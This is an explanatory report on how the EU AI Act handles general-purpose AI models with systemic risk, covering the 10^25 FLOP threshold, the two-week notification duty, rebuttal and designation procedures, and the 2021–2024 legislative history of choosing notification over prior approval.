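# Notification and pre-release documentation for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

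## Background: the models, the duties and what would count as a release gate

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, divides these systems into four levels of risk, and the law bans the practices at the top level. Chapter V of the law separately covers the models these products are built on. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission that the models exist, and must assess and limit their risks. Whether these duties can hold back a release, or only inform the regulator of it, depends on how some terms are defined, which rules are binding, and what counts as holding back.

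### The models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supplied a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of computer arithmetic, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data.

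The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less compute is general-purpose if it is broadly capable.

Only some of these models are general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

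This definition is hard to apply because it compares each model with its rivals, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as capabilities do. A developer halfway through training would have to guess how its model will compare with competitors' models that it can't inspect. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold is a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows, but the Commission has the power to change it.

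The count is cumulative and includes computation used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, but not computation used only to test the model.

Compute is a proxy, and the Commission calls it an imperfect one. The law therefore lets the Commission decide that a model below the threshold presents systemic risk, and lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model does not. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out both procedures and the duty to notify within two weeks.

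### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation duties. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission lists technical documentation (which the AI Office can request), information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two.

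Systemic-risk models get no such exemption, and their providers have several additional duties. They must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

Notification is a single act with a deadline, while reducing risk is a continuing obligation whose content depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough for release, and most of the argument over release gates is about who makes that decision.

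### Providers and the market

A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It is a provider wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. If one company commissions a model from another and markets it, the commissioning company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's online repository, the developer remains the provider, not the repository's host.

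Companies that adapt other companies' models mostly don't count as providers. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and suggest testing this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few modifications came near that threshold in 2025.

Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The guidelines give nine examples. Most are ordinary forms of release, such as access through a programming interface or a cloud service, a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website, or a mobile app. The ninth is a model that a company uses only internally, where that use is essential to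 a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The scope of this last example was later disputed, as was what else counts short of a public launch.

A rule tied to placing on the market governs release in the EU, so a developer can still launch in the United States first. If the developer rules out EU distribution altogether, but another company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market anyway, and that company becomes the model's provider.

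Placing on the market also happens only once per model. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and that everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after launch, belongs to the same model. An upgrade built on the same pre-training run is therefore not a new model, however much better it performs, and a duty that applies only at first release would not cover it. The duty to assess and limit systemic risk covers such upgrades because it applies throughout the model's life.

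Under Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The notification rule is slightly at odds with this exemption, because the Commission expects providers who can foresee crossing the compute threshold to give notice before training ends.

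### Who enforces, and which rules bind

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. The founding decision on EUR-Lex made it part of the Commission's administration, not an independent agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. National authorities, which police most AI systems, have no power to enforce Chapter V.

The AI Office is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there worked on AI safety in 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With 40 safety staff, the office can receive many documents but may struggle to read each one closely before a launch.

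The rules themselves come in three layers, and they differ in force.

The Act binds. It is a regulation, so it applies directly across the EU, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks it.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a provider is free to argue that the Commission has misread it. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them can expect the Commission to challenge it.

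The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to systemic-risk models, and it introduces the Model Report, a document on one model's risks and safeguards. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

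A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. The Code therefore carries weight even though it is voluntary, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for formal technical standards.

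### The calendar

The duties arrived in stages, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page sets out from 2025 onwards.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

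Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties were law, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them. It could already decide which models presented systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to correct problems or reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

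The 2027 deadline in the table applies to models that reached the market before August 2025 and to later versions built on the same pre-training run, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), its most consequential change was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring. The dates for general-purpose AI models did not change. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page still gives August 2027 as the date for older models.

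### Three tests for a release gate

A release gate is a rule that bars a release until some stated condition holds. Three questions help to establish whether a rule is one, and how much it could hold back:

1. Precondition: is the release unlawful until the provider has done or filed something?
2. Standstill: must the provider wait for an authority's answer?
3. Veto: can an authority stop the release beforehand?

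The Act contains an undisputed precondition for release. A provider from outside the EU may not place a model on the market until it has appointed a representative inside the EU, although no official has to approve the choice. The test is whether release is conditional on the duty, not merely whether the duty comes first. Suppose a company must send a form by March and plans to launch in June. If it forgets the form, it has broken the filing rule and may be penalised, but that makes the June launch unlawful only if the law makes the launch conditional on the form.

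A standstill is more demanding, because the company must also wait after sending the document. EU merger control is the standard example. Companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and obtain its approval before they carry it out, as the EU explained in a paper for the OECD (2018). The AI Act has a milder standstill for companies that want to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions outside the supervised schemes known as sandboxes. They must submit a plan to a national authority and wait for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

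A power passes the veto test if it lets an authority block a model's release before launch, whether or not the provider has to wait for the authority's decision. A power to order a model off the market after launch does not pass. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, because an order to the provider cannot retrieve copies already on other people's computers. Without a standstill, an authority can use a veto effectively only if it learns of the planned launch early and reviews the documentation quickly enough to decide before the provider releases the model.

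It also matters who judges whether the condition holds. If the provider judges, the law forbids release until, for example, the risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are. The Act uses this method for some high-risk systems, whose makers check their own conformity with the rules and sign a declaration on their sole responsibility. The company knows its product best, but it loses money for every week of delay, so this kind of gate depends heavily on whether anyone can check the judgement later and punish a bad one. If a regulator judges, the company needs approval, or at least no objection, from a body with no stake in the launch. This delays release, and the regulator needs enough expert staff to form its own view.

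A duty only to inform requires the provider to tell the authority something but sets no condition on the release. Such a duty may still change behaviour, since a company that must describe its safeguards to a regulator has a reason to adopt some.

It is awkward to classify a document that the provider must file before release but that nobody has to approve. Such a document passes the precondition test, so it is formally a gate, but it delays the launch only by the time it takes to write.

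The answers can also differ between the Act and the Code, because the Act's preconditions apply to every provider on the EU market, while those found only in the Code apply just to the companies that chose to sign it.

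## 2021 to 2024: how lawmakers chose notification over prior approval

An EU law usually starts as a proposal from the Commission. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on it. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, this process took almost three years. There were barely any rules for general-purpose models at the start, but by November 2023 disagreement over them had nearly caused the whole law to fail.

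None of the main texts from 2021 to 2024 would have required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Lawmakers disagreed over whether to set a precondition for release and let developers judge for themselves whether they had met it.

### 2021 and 2022: rules for products

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale and verify that they met the law's requirements. Genna (2024) recalls in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that the proposal did not precisely address foundation models, the usual name at the time for large models that can serve many purposes. A developer could therefore have put a large language model on the EU market without telling any authority, unless it marketed the model for a high-risk use.

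The Council tried to fill this gap in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. Officials had finished the text on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covered "general purpose AI systems", including those for speech recognition and translation. If customers might use such a system in a high-risk product, its provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

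Those requirements would have applied only after the Commission adapted them to general-purpose systems in follow-up legislation, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The provider would then have assessed its own system under a procedure called internal control, with no check by an outside body before release. It would also have kept the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

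A provider could also easily avoid all of these requirements by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected even to this. It argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a law based on the risks of particular uses, and warned that Europe would lose access to some systems.

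### June 2023: Parliament's precondition

Parliament went much further in its position of 14 June 2023, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position added Article 28b on foundation models, which Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) reproduces in full.

Under Article 28b, a provider had to make sure that its model complied before making it available on the market. This applied to every foundation model, large or small, including those under open-source licences. The provider had to:

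- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those it could not remove
- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and bias
- achieve "appropriate levels" of safety, predictability, interpretability and several other qualities, and test for them extensively
- write documentation for companies building on the model
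- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database.

Parliament wanted providers to register information that the public could read. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, the entries included the computing power behind the model, its capabilities and limitations, its benchmark performance, its foreseeable risks and the measures against them. Providers would also have had to explain any risk they could not mitigate.

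Article 28b made compliance a precondition for release but left providers to judge whether they had complied. Parliament mentioned independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so providers could choose another. Registration required no approval or waiting period. National authorities could request the documentation for up to ten years after release.

It was also a demanding test to set for every model. Researchers can explain only a little of what happens inside a large model, so "appropriate" interpretability is hard to define, and a provider acting in good faith might not have known whether it was allowed to launch.

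### Autumn 2023: the case for self-regulation

Several governments in the Council thought Article 28b too broad. The Commission suggested a two-tier compromise that would impose the strictest duties only on the most powerful models. TIME attributed this account to a Parliament official. Spain, which chaired the Council's work at the time, supported the idea.

In November France and Germany asked for its withdrawal, and Parliament's negotiators left the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he walked out, he would have put the law's chances at 0 or 10 percent.

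In 2023, Italy joined France and Germany in an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. A governance body could check how developers applied the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. A system of sanctions could follow only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and only after a further study of what had gone wrong.

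This plan met none of the three tests for a release gate. It required developers to produce a model card, but there was no stated requirement to do so before release, and no authority had to read the card.

The three governments argued publicly that the risks lie in the uses of AI rather than in the technology, that lawmakers should not impose "un-tested norms" on models, and that paperwork would hold back European companies. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the top level, The Decoder reported.

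The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the governments disliked the two tiers because a code binding only the largest developers, mostly American, could make customers trust smaller European providers less. They had this worry even though the exemption might have seemed to help European start-ups.

Critics saw lobbying behind the arguments. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels, describes large technology companies lobbying against rules for foundation models during the trilogues. The French company Mistral AI also complained loudly about the burden of such rules. The lobbying is well documented, but any claim about how far it changed governments' positions is an inference.

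Businesses were divided. Stanford CRFM recorded that DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members included model developers, opposed the two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. The Alliance's position makes sense because a small company that builds a medical product on someone else's model has to answer for the product, but can't easily find out how the model works unless the law requires the developer to tell it.

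Stanford CRFM proposed its own compromise on 1 December 2023. Every developer would have to register its models. To keep costs low, registration would use a digital form and involve "no subsequent approvals". Developers of high-impact models would also have to test them adversarially and open them to approved outside auditors.

However, the centre wanted to define high impact by demonstrated effects on society, such as the number of users or of products built on the model. Because a new model has no users, the stricter duties would have applied only after release, so even this relatively tough proposal could not have held back a dangerous model's first launch.

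### Ten days in which notification took shape

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the merged text that the Spanish presidency had ready for the member states' ambassadors by 28 November. The text dropped Parliament's general precondition for release and the registration duty. Instead, providers would have to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk but could argue that their model presented none, and the Commission could designate models itself. The presidency assured the governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations", with codes of practice as the way to comply.

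Under this draft, a model could qualify through its training compute or by having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could gain those users only after release, so notification on the second ground would always have come too late to delay a launch. This suggests that the drafters wanted notification mainly to find out which models the rules covered.

The next version, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), is dated 6 December, the day the final trilogue began, and differs from the previous one in important ways.

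| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| Other automatic trigger | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Notification due | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of its becoming known that the model will |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models only |
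| Duty to test adversarially | None | Systemic-risk models |
| Source of the risks to assess | Release and use | Development, release and use |

The phrase "becoming known" moved notification earlier, possibly to before training ends. Lawmakers explained why in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can tell early that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate releases and start talking to the developer. Lawmakers considered this especially important for open-source models, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release.

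The lawmakers had release in mind when they wrote the notification duty, and they wanted it to provide warning and prompt conversation. They set no waiting period and did not make notification a condition of release.

The 6 December text required developers of systemic-risk models who did not follow an approved code of practice to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance "for approval of the Commission". This is the closest the drafts came to prior approval, but the Commission would have approved the developer's way of complying, not the model, and nothing barred release in the meantime. The Act as adopted replaced "approval" with "assessment" in this clause.

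IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators settled the provisional terms for general-purpose AI early on 7 December 2023. They agreed on the rest of the law a day later. Genna describes uncertainty that lasted until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

### Where 10^25 came from

The threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in little more than a week, and neither draft contains a calculation or an explanation. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that the earlier figure matched the reporting threshold in a US executive order of October 2023. The drafters may have borrowed it from the order.

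Commission officials told journalists that they had chosen the lower figure to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They also said lawmakers had not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, which is a little hard to reconcile with that aim.

In practice, the presumption at 10^25 FLOP covered almost no model except GPT-4. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that experts thought no other model would automatically qualify. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered no model then on the market.

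The French government probably welcomed a compute threshold that covered OpenAI but not Mistral, though nothing in the texts shows that anyone chose it to spare Mistral. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who led the talks for the Council, said after the deal that Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls for now. The reason she gave was that the company was still in its research and development phase.

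### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

The same Act treats high-risk AI systems differently. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. For most systems, this assessment is not a form of prior approval.

Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for scoring creditworthiness, carry out the assessment themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments. AI in products like medical devices follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

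For that minority of systems, an outsider can stop the sale by refusing the certificate. For the rest, developers judge for themselves whether they have met the precondition for sale, as Parliament wanted for foundation models. The final rules for models contain no equivalent precondition. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants must complete an assessment before selling it, but no article requires one before the release of the far more powerful model the program runs on.

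Lawmakers chose to require a pause after notification for the companies that inspect AI products, known as notified bodies, but not for the developers of the largest models. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a prospective notified body could start work only if no objection arrived within a month of its notification. Parliament kept the wait but changed it to two weeks or two months, depending on the evidence the body supplied.

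The documented reasons for not extending conformity assessment to models are mostly the ones France, Germany and Italy gave. They argued that risk comes from how models are used, that the norms were untested, and that European developers needed room to grow. The presidency was looking for obligations light enough for the Council to accept.

A more technical reason, inferred from the drafts, is that a notified body would have had little to measure a model against. Conformity assessment measures a product against its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. The Council ran into this problem in 2022, when it had to specify that "intended purpose" should mean possible high-risk use. Official standards for testing frontier models did not exist either, and the December text let developers rely on codes of practice until they did.

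This is a reasonably good argument against requiring a certificate from an outside body in 2023, but it works less well against Article 28b, which would have required developers to examine their own models by the best methods available and delay release until they were satisfied. The objection to that article has to be about burden or legal uncertainty, and both were more serious for a rule covering every foundation model than for one covering a handful. The European Commission's later question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of training a model that reaches the threshold at tens of millions of euros. A developer with that much to spend can afford an assessment before launch. The negotiators could have kept Parliament's precondition for the top tier alone, and neither the presidency's note nor the December compromise explains why they didn't.

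The deal drew criticism both from people who had opposed regulating models at all and from people who wanted firmer rules. It imposed binding duties and set a threshold ten times lower than the American one. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar who wanted firmer rules, called the duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good" the day after the agreement, but he thought the 10^25 threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Developers of models below the threshold would not have to notify the Commission unless it designated their models itself.

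## 2024 to 2025: the two-week notification, designation and rebuttal

The December 2023 compromise became Articles 51 and 52 of the finished Act. Article 51 determines which general-purpose models are systemic-risk models, and Article 52 sets out how the Commission learns about them. Developers had to wait for the Commission's guidelines to learn the exact day a notification was due and which operations to count. The guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply.

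### Which models a provider must notify

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, not to the compute threshold above which the Act presumes them. Read literally, it would cover an exceptionally good model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The European Commission reads it more narrowly. A footnote in its guidelines lists only two events that currently trigger the duty: a model crosses the compute threshold, or another company makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add other triggers, such as benchmark scores, by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that it adopts itself.

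The narrow reading is easier to apply, because a developer can count operations much more easily than it can prove how its model compares with the best in the world. But according to the same guidelines, the extra duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very capable model below the threshold could therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks without having to notify the Commission.

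### What starts the two-week clock

The provider must notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below, the developer should track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify if the total crosses the threshold or is expected to. Notice may be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold.

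It's still not obvious on which day a developer knows its model will meet the threshold. A lab may have three draft plans for its next training run and settle the model's size only in the week before it starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that notice should be due when the developer commits resources to pre-training. They also think regulators need to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty. Commitment is a sensible marker because it usually leaves a record, such as a budget approval, that an official could later ask to see. The guidelines come close to this proposal but don't fix a day.

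The rule also doesn't guarantee notice before training starts. A developer that makes its estimate on a Monday and starts the run that Wednesday can lawfully notify 12 days into training.

The Act binds those who place models on the EU market, so a developer that trains a model only for customers elsewhere has nothing to notify. If it later decides to launch in the EU, Article 52 provides no separate starting point for the two-week notification period, and the Commission might learn of the model very late.

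### Which operations count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

| Counts towards the threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model, including adversarial tests |
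| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Training helper models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during its training |
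| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

A developer that generates 100 text samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

The exclusion of parent models matters more. Developers often train a large model and then train a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it, which is called distillation. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train the parent and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model, including generating its private training data with the parent. The smaller model falls below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the parent. If the company releases only the smaller model, it may have nothing to notify.

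Providers can choose how to estimate the total, as long as they believe the figure is accurate to within 30 percent and they document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two methods. In the first, the developer works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software corrects the model. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

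In the second method, the developer works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the share of that speed the developer achieves.

### A training run in 2027

For example, a developer might plan a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times the threshold. Even if the estimate is 30 percent too high, the model would still exceed it.

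Suppose the developer's cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. That would require roughly 16,200 Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, the utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. The run lasts 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days. The total reaches 10^25 operations after 1.25 million seconds, on day 15.

If the developer fixes the plan on 1 February 2027 and starts training on 1 March, the dates are as follows.

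| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer fixes the plan, so it knows the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 March | Training begins |
| 15 March | The count passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 March | Last day to notify, if only the actual crossing started the clock |
| 22 April | The pre-training run ends |

The phrase "becomes known" makes the deadline six weeks earlier in this case, before the model exists. The Commission hears about the model 66 days before pre-training ends, and the developer will normally need more time after pre-training to fine-tune and test it.

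It is harder to predict whether smaller models will cross the threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens would take an estimated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold but close enough that a 30 percent error would put it above. The developer doesn't have to notify yet. If it later decides to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 and the two-week notification period starts when it makes that decision.

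### What the notification contains

The Act requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. According to the guidelines, this is mainly the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. For the 2027 model, the notification could consist of the figure 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a page of explanation. According to the European Commission, providers send the notification to a dedicated email address at the AI Office, which also has practical guidance on how to notify.

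The guidelines don't require the notification to include test results, a description of the safeguards or a launch date. A developer couldn't supply most of this before training anyway. The early deadline gives the AI Office time but very little information, and anything more it learns at this stage has to come from the conversation that the notification is supposed to start.

Officials also have limited means of checking the figure. Erben and colleagues discuss several, such as comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the two results can't help officials detect a training run that nobody has declared.

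### Rebuttal

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, although it crosses the threshold. The provider may therefore have to make this rebuttal before it has trained the model.

The more promising argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. The provider should support this with benchmark results or, if the model isn't ready, with forecasts, for example based on how its smaller models improved with scale. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, and the tools it will use. The AI Office can therefore learn much more about a model from a rebuttal than from a notification alone.

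The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the 2027 developer would start with a weaker case than one whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risk. The Commission rules out the most obvious version of this argument, that the provider's safeguards make the model safe. It considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. That seems right, because otherwise a provider could promise safeguards and then have no duty to maintain them.

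It's unclear when this second argument could still succeed. Since a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, a provider might argue that a very capable model will only ever serve a few customers in a harmless field. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

The provider bears the burden of proof. To overturn the presumption of high-impact capabilities, its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider with mixed evidence should expect to lose. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

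Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Commission's silence doesn't count as approval, unlike in real-world tests of high-risk systems, where a regulator's silence can. The provider's duties continue until the Commission decides.

Suppose the 2027 developer files a rebuttal on 15 February, launches in June and hears from the Commission in September. It didn't have to postpone the launch, but it had to follow all the rules for systemic-risk models while it waited for the decision. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, those rules have applied since the model met the condition, and a developer that ignored them has been in breach all along. If the Commission accepts it, the rules stop applying only from the day the developer receives the decision.

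If a decision under Article 52 is slow, the provider does some months of compliance work but loses no sales. This is nearly the reverse of a standstill under merger control, where a slow decision holds up the deal, so companies press the authority to hurry.

Acceptance isn't final either. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it submitted was substantially incomplete, wrong or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and can also designate the model later on other grounds.

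### Designation

The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk without a notification. It has two powers to do this, which work differently.

Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. The provider's duties then date from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify.

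Article 52(4) covers models that never crossed the threshold, or whose importance lies in something other than compute. The Commission may designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

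- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users.

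The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The draft of 28 November 2023 made this figure an automatic trigger for notification, but in the Act it is part of one of seven criteria for designation. A popular model with modest capabilities could in principle qualify.

Officials can judge several of these criteria before a launch, including the size of the model and its data, but not the number of users. The Act's preamble also acknowledges that people may understand a model's capabilities better after it reaches the market (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Designation will usually come after release, particularly for models below the threshold, because no rule requires anyone to tell the Commission about those models in advance.

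The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point for the provider, but it doesn't bind the Commission.

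Article 52(4) refers only to the scientific panel's alerts about concrete risks, not to its alerts that a model meets the conditions for classification, although the latter would seem the more natural basis for a designation. This may be a drafting error, but it hardly matters, because the Commission can always act on its own initiative on what the panel tells it. The panel is useful mainly because it gives the small AI Office more people to help monitor models.

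A provider that disagrees with a designation under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to consider each request, but it may decline to reassess. If it keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. A model that was among the best when it was designated may be ordinary by the time its provider can first request a reassessment.

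### Modified models

If a company modifies another developer's systemic-risk model and the modification passes the Commission's one-third test for training compute, the Act's presumption also applies to the new model. The company must then notify in the same way as a developer that trains from scratch.

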